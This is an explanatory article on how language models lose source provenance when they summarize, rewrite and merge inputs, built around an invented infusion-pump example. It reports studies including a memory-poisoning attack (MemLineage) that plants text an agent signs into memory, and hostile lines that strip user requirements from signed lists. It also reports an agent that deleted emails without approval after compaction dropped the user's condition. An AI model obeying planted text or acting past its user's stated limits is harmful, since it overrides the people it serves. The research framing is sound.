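# Loss of provenance when language models summarize, rewrite and merge their inputs

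## What a signature on a source proves, and why it stops at the model

The provenance of a piece of content is where it came from and what happened to it on the way. The usual way to prove part of a digital document's provenance is a digital signature, a short piece of data that lets a recipient check who issued the document and whether anyone has changed it since. A signature covers only the exact bytes that were signed. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, take in documents and produce new text, such as a summary, a rewording or one paragraph that combines five files. The new text consists of different bytes, so no signature on the inputs covers it. Lineage, the record that links a derived text to its inputs, is lost at that point.

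The following case is invented, and it serves as the running example. A hospital runs an assistant on top of a language model. The assistant receives three inputs about the P-40, an infusion pump (a device that feeds medicine into a patient's vein at a set rate):

- Input A is a notice that the manufacturer has signed: pump P-40, batch 7, "may overheat above 35 °C; cause not confirmed".
- Input B is an unsigned forum post: batch 8 overheats too.
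- Input C is a log that the hospital has signed: staff replaced two batch 7 pumps.

The model writes: "P-40 pumps from batches 7 and 8 overheat in warm rooms, and the hospital has replaced two. Overheating can stop an infusion without an alarm."

The last sentence comes from no input. It may be true, but nobody could find it by reading A, B and C.

### Hashing, signing and verifying

To sign its notice, the manufacturer needs two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The procedure then has three steps.

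1. **Hash the bytes.** A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, the hash. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signature standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, relies on hash functions with two properties: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash.
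2. **Sign the hash.** The manufacturer's software computes the signature from the hash and the private key. The signature travels with the notice.
3. **Recompute and compare.** The hospital hashes the notice it received and runs a check on the new hash, the signature and the manufacturer's public key. The check passes only if the signature matches both that hash and that key.

A change of one character gives a completely different hash. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If someone changes 35 °C to 45 °C in the notice, the hospital computes a hash that the signature does not fit, and verification fails. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, ran this as a sanity check on 300 signed messages between AI agents. They made three one-byte changes to each, one at a time, and all 900 altered versions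 failed. So did all 600 signatures that they made with another agent's key. (Their scheme, Ed25519, takes the message itself as its input and skips the separate hashing step. For the recipient nothing changes.)

Harmless edits also cause verification to fail. *Rewriting the Response Path*, a 2026 study of intermediaries that tamper with AI responses on their way to the user, found that signing a response's prose caused every reformatted response to be rejected, and that a plain byte-level signature failed when two data fields swapped places. Signing only the fields that determine what the agent executes, after software had put them into a standard form, reduced false rejections to zero. This works because a command has fields with exact values. Prose has no standard form that would turn "may overheat above 35 °C" and "can get too hot once the room passes 35 °C" into the same bytes.

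### What a valid signature leaves open

If the signature on the notice verifies, the hospital knows that the holder of a particular private key signed these bytes and that the bytes have not changed since. It still has to confirm that the key belongs to the manufacturer. NIST gives the example of a person who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims that the President of the United States signed it. The usual protection is a certificate, in which a trusted authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular party.

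A valid signature on the manufacturer's notice does not prove that the pumps overheat. If the manufacturer's engineers misread a thermometer, the signature will still verify. Cryptographers distinguish unforgeability from semantic truth, and *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to the records AI systems keep. Signing a document's history along with the document does not solve the problem, because a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete (*Who Wrote This?*, 2026).

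NIST warns that a failed signature check doesn't show whether the data is correct either. Someone may have falsified the notice, or only corrected a spelling mistake in it.

### How a model turns inputs into text

A language model produces tokens, which are words or fragments of words, one after another. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, write the process as a product of probabilities. With X for the question or instruction, C for the documents and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the successive tokens of the answer Y, it looks like this:

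p(Y | C, X) = p(y₁ | C, X) × p(y₂ | C, X, y₁) × p(y₃ | C, X, y₁, y₂) × …

The context is everything the model is given for one answer, including instructions, documents, tool results and earlier messages. The function p also depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed while the model answers. At each step, the model uses the whole context, the answer so far and the weights to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token and appends it to the answer, and the next step begins.

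Each step outputs only a token, with no record of its origin. In the pump text, "P-40" might repeat the manufacturer's notice, "8" might depend on the forum post, and "alarm" might come from parametric knowledge, which the model learned in training and stores in its weights without a link to any document. A reader can't distinguish these cases from the tokens alone.

The model could write "according to the manufacturer" in front of a claim, but it generates those words by the same process as all the others. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of provenance. Claimed provenance is what a text asserts about its own origin, such as the mention of the manufacturer in the pump text, even if it is accurate. Role-based provenance is the position a message occupies in the conversation format, such as the slot for tool results. Authenticated provenance rests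 on something outside the text, such as a code that only the holder of a secret key could have computed. The distinction matters because a text alone cannot identify its origin if two different origins could each have produced it.

How much of the link to a source a reader can restore by hand depends on what the model did with the source.

| Operation | What the model might write | What a reader can still do |
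|---|---|---|
| Copying | "may overheat above 35 °C; cause not confirmed" | Search for the words in the notice, then verify the notice |
| Paraphrasing | "Batch 7 can get too hot once the room passes 35 °C. Nobody has confirmed why." | Compare the meaning of the new wording with that of the old |
| Summarizing | "Batch 7 of the P-40 may have an overheating problem." | Compare meanings, and also look for what the summary left out |
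| Merging | "Batches 7 and 8 overheat." | Find every source involved and work out which part rests on which |

Even the copied line does not verify on its own, because an ordinary signature covers the whole notice (some special schemes let a signature survive quotation). But the reader can easily trace the line back to the full notice, which does verify. Merged text has more than one source to trace. In the last row, "overheat" applies both to batch 7, about which the manufacturer published a signed warning, and to batch 8, about which somebody posted on a forum. If the assistant displayed the manufacturer's signature next to the pump text as a mark of quality, the signature would fail verification against the new text. Unless someone checked it, the forum's claim would appear to have the manufacturer's backing.

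### Four questions about the output

A nurse who reads the pump text might want to know whether it is unaltered, whether the sources support it, which sources influenced it, or who is responsible for it. These are separate questions, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

Checking whether the text has been altered is easy. The hospital can sign the output when the model produces it, and the nurse's software can verify that signature as before. The signature protects the whole text from then on, including the unsourced sentence about alarms.

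Support and influence are harder to keep apart, because researchers have called both "attribution". *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates them formally. Corroborative attribution compares the content of a statement with that of a source. The paper lists three standards for a match: the source contains the statement word for word, the statement paraphrases the source and keeps its truth conditions, or the statement follows logically from the source. Contributive attribution measures how much a source influenced the model, by comparing the model with one that never had the source.

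Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that says the moon's diameter is "3,475 kilometers" and is then retrained without one of its training documents. If the new model answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed, since the original claim no longer follows from the answer. If the new model answers "3,475,000 meters", it makes the same claim in different units, so on this test the document did not contribute. The formal definition covers only training documents, but in an appendix they extend the idea to the context by asking what the model would have written without the source.

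A source supports a statement if a reader of the source could confirm the statement from it. A source influenced a statement if the model would have written something else without it. Support does not depend on the model. If a nurse had typed the pump text herself, the same sources would support the same parts of it. Support also doesn't make a statement true. The forum post supports the claim that batch 8 overheats, but the post may be wrong. Influence depends on the particular model and its inputs.

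A source can support an answer while having almost no measurable influence on it. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with pandas, a software library for data tables. A passage in the context correctly states that a certain command works in version 1.x of the library, and the model gives that answer. But the model may have learned the same fact in training, in which case it would give the same answer without the passage. A method that scores passages by the effect of deleting them would then give this one a low score, and a user who trusted the score would discard the evidence that confirms the answer.

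A source can also influence a text without supporting what it says. Worledge and colleagues note that methods for tracing influence back to training data can flag documents unrelated to the content of the output. The pump text could contain an example. Suppose the model would have stopped after its first sentence if the hospital log's mention of a hospital had not led it to add a remark about infusions and alarms. The log then influenced the last sentence, but a reader who opens the log to confirm that sentence finds two replaced pumps and nothing about alarms.

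A signature on a model's output can settle, at least formally, which person or organisation answers for the text, but it doesn't show that the text's sources were harmless. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an attack on AI agents that exploits this limit. The attacker plants harmless-looking pieces of text in web pages or documents and waits for the agent to summarize them and store the summary in its memory, signed with its own key. Because the agent did produce the summary, a signature check cannot distinguish it from a benign one. In a scripted test with three kinds of attack on an agent's memory, a defence that used only signatures and a tamper-evident log stopped one kind but failed against the other two, including this one.

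The experiment by Chen and colleagues measured a closely related failure. One model extracted the mandatory requirements from a user's request into a list, ordinary code signed the list, and other models worked from it. Before extraction, the researchers added a hostile line to the request, which withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the model to leave it out. All 129 signed lists from these runs verified. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the targeted requirement was missing or wrong in 62.5% of the lists, and the share of runs that ended in a decision against the user's actual requirements rose from 14.6% to 37.5%. With gpt-oss-20b, the targeted requirement was missing or wrong in every list. These are small models and the hostile lines followed fixed templates, so the rates may not carry over to stronger systems. Lists from a stronger system would still verify, because verification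 does not depend on how the signed text was produced. A hospital that signs the pump text takes responsibility for both of its sentences, but it needs another reason to believe them.

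## What summarizing, rewriting and merging remove

A nurse could act on the pump text, but she would know less than someone who had read the three inputs.

| | In the inputs | In the pump text |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it | The manufacturer, a forum user and the hospital's staff | No source for the overheating claim |
| How sure they were | Batch 7 "may overheat" | Both batches "overheat" |
| When and under what conditions it held | Above 35 °C | "In warm rooms" |
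| Whether anyone had checked it | The manufacturer had not confirmed the cause; the forum post shows no sign of a check | Nothing |
| Which source said which part | Only the forum post mentions batch 8; the two replaced pumps came from batch 7 | One sentence about both batches, and no batch for the replaced pumps |

The vaguer wording could mislead her. A ward at 27 °C feels warm, so she might stop using a pump that the notice gives her no reason to distrust. She might read "has replaced two" as one pump from each batch, and take that as the hospital's own evidence against batch 8. The text also has no dates. If the manufacturer withdraws its notice next month, a later reader of the pump text can't tell that it is based on the withdrawn notice.

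Merging also added claims. Neither the manufacturer nor the forum user wrote that "batches 7 and 8 overheat," and "in warm rooms" extends the manufacturer's condition to a batch it never wrote about. A reader who sees two batches in one sentence may even suspect a fault in the pump's design, since a bad production run would normally affect only one, but no input contains evidence of a design fault.

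### Certainty and scope after a single rewrite

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 language models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

- The original describes a specific or counted group, and the summary describes a whole category of people or things.
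- The original reports a result in the past tense, and the summary puts it in the present.
- The original describes a finding, and the summary recommends an action.

One abstract reported that a vein procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers asked only for a summary, the number rose to 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3 70B. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the Claude models. For the full articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with ones that medical experts had written for other experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the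 odds of a broad conclusion compared with asking only for a summary.

These counts cover the form of a conclusion, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader version. A change of tense alone is a mild fault, but "is" in place of "was" hides that a claim rests on one sample at one time.

The models in that study are now old. The closest test on 2026 models measured certainty instead of scope. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, or rewrite them for newspaper readers or patients. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgments agreed with the consensus of human raters somewhat better than a typical single rater's did, though the raters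 often disagreed with each other.

Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75% of the rewrites expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The main tests used small or mid-sized models, so the researchers ran two of the tasks again on larger ones:

| Model | News rewrites with changed certainty | Of all news rewrites, raised | Radiology paraphrases with changed certainty | Of all radiology paraphrases, raised |
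|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

In its news rewrites, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it, so inflated certainty is common but not universal. The style of science journalism may explain some of these changes, but human-written news articles about the same findings changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases. The comparison is imperfect because the journalists had their own aims and other information.

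Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered paraphrases of scientific findings from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common.

The two studies had conflicting results on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at temperature 0, where the output varies least. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at temperature 0, mostly towards greater certainty. The studies tested different models and measured different things, so a hospital shouldn't rely on this setting to preserve hedges.

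Outright contradictions seem to be rare. In *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark in which models summarize scientific papers at several lengths, the versions contradicted each other in at most 0.4% of cases. However, software that only detects contradictions would miss a change from "batch 7 may overheat" to "batch 7 overheats", because the two statements don't contradict each other.

### Drift over many rounds

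A text may go through several models before anyone reads it. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested the effect of this on 150 short texts each from collections of book summaries, film scripts and news. In each of 100 rounds, a model translated the English text into another language and back, and the next round started from the result. After each round, a stronger model split the text into small claims and checked them against the original.

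One news item began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, repeatedly translated it into Thai and back. By round 10, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell from it. By round 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation. By round 100, the compensation went to a small car that a rock had hit. The number 50,000 remained throughout, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payout. A reader who checked only that the figure appears in the original would find it and miss the change in meaning.

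The speed of the drift depended on the translation route. With Llama on the news texts, the factual score (from 0 to 1) fell by an average of 0.004 per round through French and 0.018 through Thai. When two models took turns and each round went through four languages, only about 5% of the claims still agreed with the original after ten rounds (50 translations). Repeatedly rephrasing 30 news texts in English also lost facts steadily, with no clear levelling off by round 100. Stricter instructions slowed the drift, and at a temperature close to zero the score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. The models were all small (7 to 9 billion weights), and few real documents go through 100 rounds.

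Belem and colleagues ran a shorter chain of five paraphrasing rounds on newer models. Most of the change in certainty came in the first round for scientific findings, but it kept growing in later rounds for radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty barely changed. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words per 100 words, which left more for later rounds to remove, but the researchers did not establish that this was the cause. The pump notice, with its "may" and "not confirmed", looks more like a radiology report than a scientific finding.

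### Compression inside one agent

An agent can lose the same information without passing its text to anyone else. A long task eventually fills the agent's context, and the usual remedy is compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this. The software has the model summarize the whole conversation, then replaces the conversation with the summary. Most popular agents do the same. Compaction removes 90–99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and two runs may keep different details. The summary is then the agent's only record of that stretch of work, and the next summary builds on it, as *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out. Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

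*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how compaction affects the conditions a user sets for a task. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, but added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the researchers sent a neutral message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The condition was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30.

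The researchers then inserted 15 different conditions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, taken from chats, tool use and online research. On average, 17% of the conditions survived compaction. With GPT-5.4-mini, retention ranged from 6.7% to 98%. The researchers also tested 126 conditions already present in GitHub issues (bug reports and change requests for software projects) that coding agents had worked on. No method kept more than 28.6% of these. Retention was much higher in shorter histories, at about 90% for 10,000 tokens in the tool-use setting. When a small model copied the conditions from the user's messages into a separate list, over 90% survived in all three settings. The conditions were instructions, so the percentages don't carry over directly to factual qualifiers such as "above 35 °C". But qualifiers are easy to drop for a similar reason, because the sentence still makes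 sense without them.

Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) argues that plain-text notes obscure who said something and how much authority it had. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that two memory products turned a hedged remark into a statement of fact in all 10 constructed tests, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, also found that ordinary summaries and stored notes often leave out that a claim was unverified.

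Repeated rewriting damages notes even when the evidence behind them is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with 19 abstract reasoning puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its notes after each. By the tenth pass, it solved only about 53% of the puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it solved every puzzle. Across their experiments, the researchers found notes that had merged unlike cases and lost the conditions under which a lesson applied.

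Nineteen puzzles is a small set, but the drop reappeared in ten repeat runs on a set of 33. Newer models that managed their own notes also got worse after an initial gain. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, peaked at 80% with them, and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so its notes still helped. Agents that kept the raw records of earlier tasks did about as well as agents with rewritten lessons.

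Ordinary code can lose provenance too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system in which software merged similar lessons and rebuilt each record from a fixed list of fields. The software deleted any field not on the list, including the number of cases that supported each lesson, without an error message. The developers now compare the total number of supporting cases before and after every merge.

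### Which losses a reader can repair

A summary is meant to leave things out. A nurse with ten seconds needs to know that some P-40 pumps may overheat, and she doesn't need three files. Models also benefit from shorter texts. *Slipstream* (2026) cites work in which accuracy fell as the context grew, even though all the relevant information was still there. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes justified and can make science easier to understand. Omitting "cause not confirmed" doesn't by itself make a summary faulty. It matters more whether someone who needs that detail can recover it.

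The nurse can recover much of what was removed from the pump text if the hospital kept the inputs and she knows where to find them. The notice still contains "may", "35 °C" and "not confirmed", and the log shows that both replaced pumps came from batch 7. *You don't need long context* (2026) similarly argues that compaction need not destroy anything if the software keeps every message and lets the agent look it up. But the nurse needs a reason to look, and nothing in the sentence "Pumps overheat" suggests that a "may" is missing. Agents have the same problem, because *Beyond Compaction* (2026) describes errors from compaction as "not detectable from the compacted context alone".

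If nobody kept the inputs, the missing details are gone for good. *KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument for this. Let H be the full history and C(H) its compressed version. Since compression discards information, two different histories can end up as the same short text:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

If the notice had instead read "overheats above 28 °C in every unit tested", the model might have written the same pump text. A reader with only that text can't work out which notice the manufacturer sent, so she can't tell whether it covers a room at 30 °C. The model could have kept the right detail only if it had been clear in advance that somebody would ask about 30 °C.

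Some information is missing from the sources themselves. Suppose a technician had phoned the manufacturer about the forum post and learned that batch 8 contains the same faulty part. The post would have no record of that call, so the nurse couldn't learn from it that anyone had checked. The sources also don't show which of them influenced the text.

None of the inputs contains the merged claim that batch 8 overheats in warm rooms, so the nurse has no source to open for it. She can discover this by reading all the inputs if there are three, but she probably won't read three hundred.

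The forum post may also change after the model has read it. If the post now describes batch 8 as fine, the nurse can't tell whether the model misread it or read an earlier version. With a hash stored when the model read the post, she could detect a later edit, but she would need a saved copy to see the earlier text.

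## How a model mixes its sources with what it learned in training

The nurse can't use saved copies of the inputs to trace the last sentence of the pump text, "Overheating can stop an infusion without an alarm." None of the three inputs mentions alarms, so the claim came from the model's weights. The model uses its weights to produce every answer, even when it is instructed to use only the documents. That instruction makes some tokens less likely, but the model processes it with the same weights.

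The sentence might repeat what a manual in the training text said about a different pump. It might also combine facts that never appeared together in one document, leaving no single source for the nurse to find. The inputs still influenced the sentence, since the model wouldn't have written about pumps without them.

The claim about batch 7 has the opposite problem. Suppose the manufacturer published its notice years ago and the model's training text included it. The model could then have taken the claim from the notice in its context, from its training, or from both. An invented calculation shows why nobody can divide the credit between the two. Say the model writes "overheat" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a score that starts at −2. The notice in the context and the learned fact each add 4 to the score.

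| What the model has | Score | Probability of "overheat" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 12% |
| Only the notice, or only the learned fact | 2 | 88% |
| Both | 6 | 99.8% |

The notice raises the probability by 76 percentage points in a model that never learned the fact, but by only 12 in a model that did, so scores based on removing a document can undervalue it. Likewise, learning the fact adds 76 points without the notice and 12 with it. The two numbers measure the notice's effect under different conditions, and neither is its "real" share of the 99.8%.

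### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. For every token, the model keeps a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand. Each layer changes the hidden states in two steps.

1. **Attention heads move information between tokens.** For the token at position i, a head computes zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W xⱼ). Here xⱼ is the hidden state at position j, the matrix W selects what the head carries over from it, and Aᵢⱼ sets how much position i takes from position j. Content from the manufacturer's notice can reach the answer in this way.
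2. **A feed-forward layer works on each token separately.** Each of its neurons compares the hidden state with a pattern learned in training. The better the match, the more strongly the neuron adds its own learned list of numbers. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, cite a line of earlier work that treats these layers as a store of facts, which attention heads then read.

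The model adds the results of both steps to the same hidden state, and the final hidden state determines the scores for the next token. The sum doesn't show what was added, because different combinations of the notice and the training text can produce the same hidden state, just as 7 plus 5 and 9 plus 3 both make 12.

Researchers test this picture by switching off parts of a model and checking how its answers change, which gives causal evidence, whereas observing hidden states gives only correlations. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) identified 100 attention heads that contributed most when a model answered from a document and 100 that contributed most when it answered from memory. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered the score on two question sets by 14% to 64%, while switching off random heads barely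 changed it. The model still answered well from documents without the memory heads, but switching off the document heads also made it worse at answering from memory, probably because those heads help it process the question.

An attention head can carry content without copying words. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the answer was the name "Yuki" and the relevant passage mentioned Kiasma, a museum in Helsinki. One head paid only moderate attention to a token in that passage, yet through that head the passage's 12 tokens added 4.7 to the score for "Yuki", compared with 0.23 for 12 tokens elsewhere. The paper also reports that switching off 50 such heads reduced the model's score for answers from the text from 0.401 to zero but did not change its recall from memory. A paraphrase can therefore depend on a source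 even when a search for shared words finds nothing.

The best causal evidence on how the two steps interact comes from models that accept both text and images. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave such models a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then asked about the subject by name or with a picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory in 2% of cases when given the name and 83% when given the picture. The gap was smaller or absent in some other models and for some other questions.

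The researchers then intervened in the smaller models of three families, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral. When they switched off five neighbouring feed-forward layers at the picture's tokens, the models shifted towards the false statement, which suggests that these layers had supplied the remembered fact. With names, blocking attention from the name to the false statement made the remembered answer much more likely. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers restored the feed-forward outputs from a normal run, so attention to the document had been suppressing recall in the feed-forward layers. With pictures, the models seem to identify the subject too late for this suppression to occur.

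Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the parts of Gemma-2b do not each handle only one kind of knowledge, so the active parts do not reveal whether an answer came from the input or from training. They switched off attention heads one at a time and compared the effects for two kinds of false context, a single sentence and a persuasive paragraph. For two of the four most influential heads, switching them off had opposite effects in the two contexts. The effects of changing several components together were also unpredictable. With a persuasive false paragraph, intervening on three components raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but intervening on ten raised it only to 0.14.

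There are also doubts that feed-forward layers are the main store of facts. In a 2025 keynote, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Isabelle Augenstein reported that her group could remove most of the feed-forward neurons it studied without changing a model's predictions much. She suggested that attention weights also encode knowledge. Tighidet and colleagues found neurons in the last layer that suppress copying from the context, but their effect was small. When 12 of them were switched off in the small model Phi-1.5, 0.4% of its memory-based answers changed to answers from the context, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

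Information from a model's sources and from its training can be present at once. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* traced both through a model's layers and found that they travel through largely separate attention circuits and coexist without one directly suppressing the other. Paraselli and colleagues did find suppression, but the two results may be compatible, since suppression can weaken a remembered fact without erasing it. The causal experiments described here all used open models with at most about 14 billion weights, and much larger models may not work the same way.

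### When a document contradicts the model

A simpler kind of experiment needs no access to a model's internals. Researchers choose a fact the model states correctly from memory, put a false version in the context, and count how often the model gives each answer. For example, a model that reads "Paris is the capital of Italy" and then has to complete "Paris is the capital of" can answer "Italy" from the context or "France" from memory.

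Early results differed on how often models accept a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in existing passages, and their models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2023) used fluently written false passages, and their models accepted them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026) reports both figures in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* and attributes the gap to the quality of the passages. A passage with one replaced name still contains details that fit the original name, which may make the false answer less plausible. He did not test this explanation himself.

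He tested three other conditions, with five models and 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The context was one false sentence. In the first condition, the model received the sentence with the question. In the second, it answered from memory and then received the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, he told the model to rely on its own knowledge. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence. "Obscure" and "famous" are the bottom and top thirds of the questions, ranked by their subjects' Wikipedia page views.

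| Model | Sentence alone, obscure / famous | After the model's own answer, obscure / famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% | 51% |

The instruction had the largest effect for most models. When Jeripity Venkata told the same models to use only the document, they followed the false sentence almost every time. The format of the conversation also mattered. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence in 98% of cases when the user's message quoted its earlier answer, but in 84% when that answer appeared as a separate turn.

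Once models had committed to an answer, they were more resistant to changing it when the subject was famous, although the effect was weak for Gemini. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues) describes a similar pattern, in which models favour memory for facts they are confident about and the context for less familiar ones.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these rates. Without any document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the "memory" in many of these conflicts was a wrong answer. Some of the difference between obscure and famous subjects may reflect whether the models had learned the answers at all. DeepSeek's low rates after its own answer don't show that it strongly favored memory, because about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither answer. Some false sentences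 were absurd, such as one that named John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, a series that began decades after his death.

For the hospital, the experiment suggests that telling the model to follow the documents can make it favour them when they directly contradict what it learned in training. The experiment doesn't show that the same instruction would have kept out the sentence about alarms, since that sentence contradicts nothing in the inputs.

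### When source and memory agree

Conflict tests work because the document and the model's memory lead to different answers. If the notice and the model's memory both contain the warning that batch 7 may overheat, the model writes the same thing whichever it used, so we can't identify the source from the output. A model that follows a document in 99% of conflicts may therefore still rely mostly on memory when the two agree.

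A model's sources probably agree with what it learned in training more often than they conflict with it. Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in text that systems actually retrieve, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their importance. Models may also rely more on memory when there is less conflict. In follow-up work she describes, conflicts often pushed models towards the context when they verified claims, while models relied more on memory for common-sense questions, where conflicts were fewer.

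*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes documents that support, complement, conflict with or are irrelevant to what a model knows. The sentence about alarms is a complementary case, because the model added a fact that the documents didn't contain. Jeripity Venkata cites a finding from the same work that six models stopped using what they knew in over 60% of cases once they had a document, whether or not the document was relevant.

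*When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) studied cases of agreement by splitting answers into short sentences and looking for each one in the context. It counted sentences without a match as memory. This method would correctly identify the claim about alarms as memory. But because it treats support as influence, it would attribute every matched sentence to the context, including those the model would have written without it.

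### Classifying answers from internal states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained one to tell whether an answer came from the context or from memory. Earlier probes had learned from conflicts, so they might have detected how a model resolves a contradiction instead of which source it used. Brink and colleagues avoided this with a dataset called AttriWiki, in which only one source should be available for each answer. They built it from 20,000 Wikipedia pages:

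1. They picked up to three named people, places or other entities from each passage.
2. They tested in three ways whether the model could produce the name without seeing it. One success was enough to count the name as known.
3. If the model knew the name, they removed it from the passage, so the model had to use memory. If the model didn't know it, they left it in, so the model had to use the passage. (They removed a different name from these passages, so that a gap alone wouldn't give the answer away.)
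4. They added a cue for the missing or visible name, let the model complete it, and recorded the hidden states.

Their main probe averages the hidden states of all layers, with learned weights, into one list of numbers h. It then computes p = σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned and σ turns the result into a probability that the answer came from memory. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured performance with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On passages left out of training, the probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. A classifier given only the passage scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording of the passages partly indicated whether the answer came from memory.

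The probe also transferred to two other question sets without new training, with an accuracy of 0.92 to nearly 1. But a classifier could get a perfect score on these sets just by checking for a passage, since every question in one set came with a passage and none in the other did. Brink and colleagues ruled out this shortcut by pairing known facts with random passages, and the probe still classified 92% of those answers as memory. When the unrelated passage happened to contain the correct answer word for word, however, accuracy with Llama fell to 0.724. The probe apparently responds in part to a repeated word, even where the passage doesn't support the answer.

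When the passage and the model's memory were each enough to produce the answer, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as context-based. The researchers take this as evidence that the probe doesn't simply detect whether a model learned a fact in training. The result is weaker evidence of which source the models used, because there is no independent record of the source in these cases. The probe was trained on examples with one source each and has only two labels. It might label the claim about batch 7 "context" even if the model would have written the same claim from memory alone.

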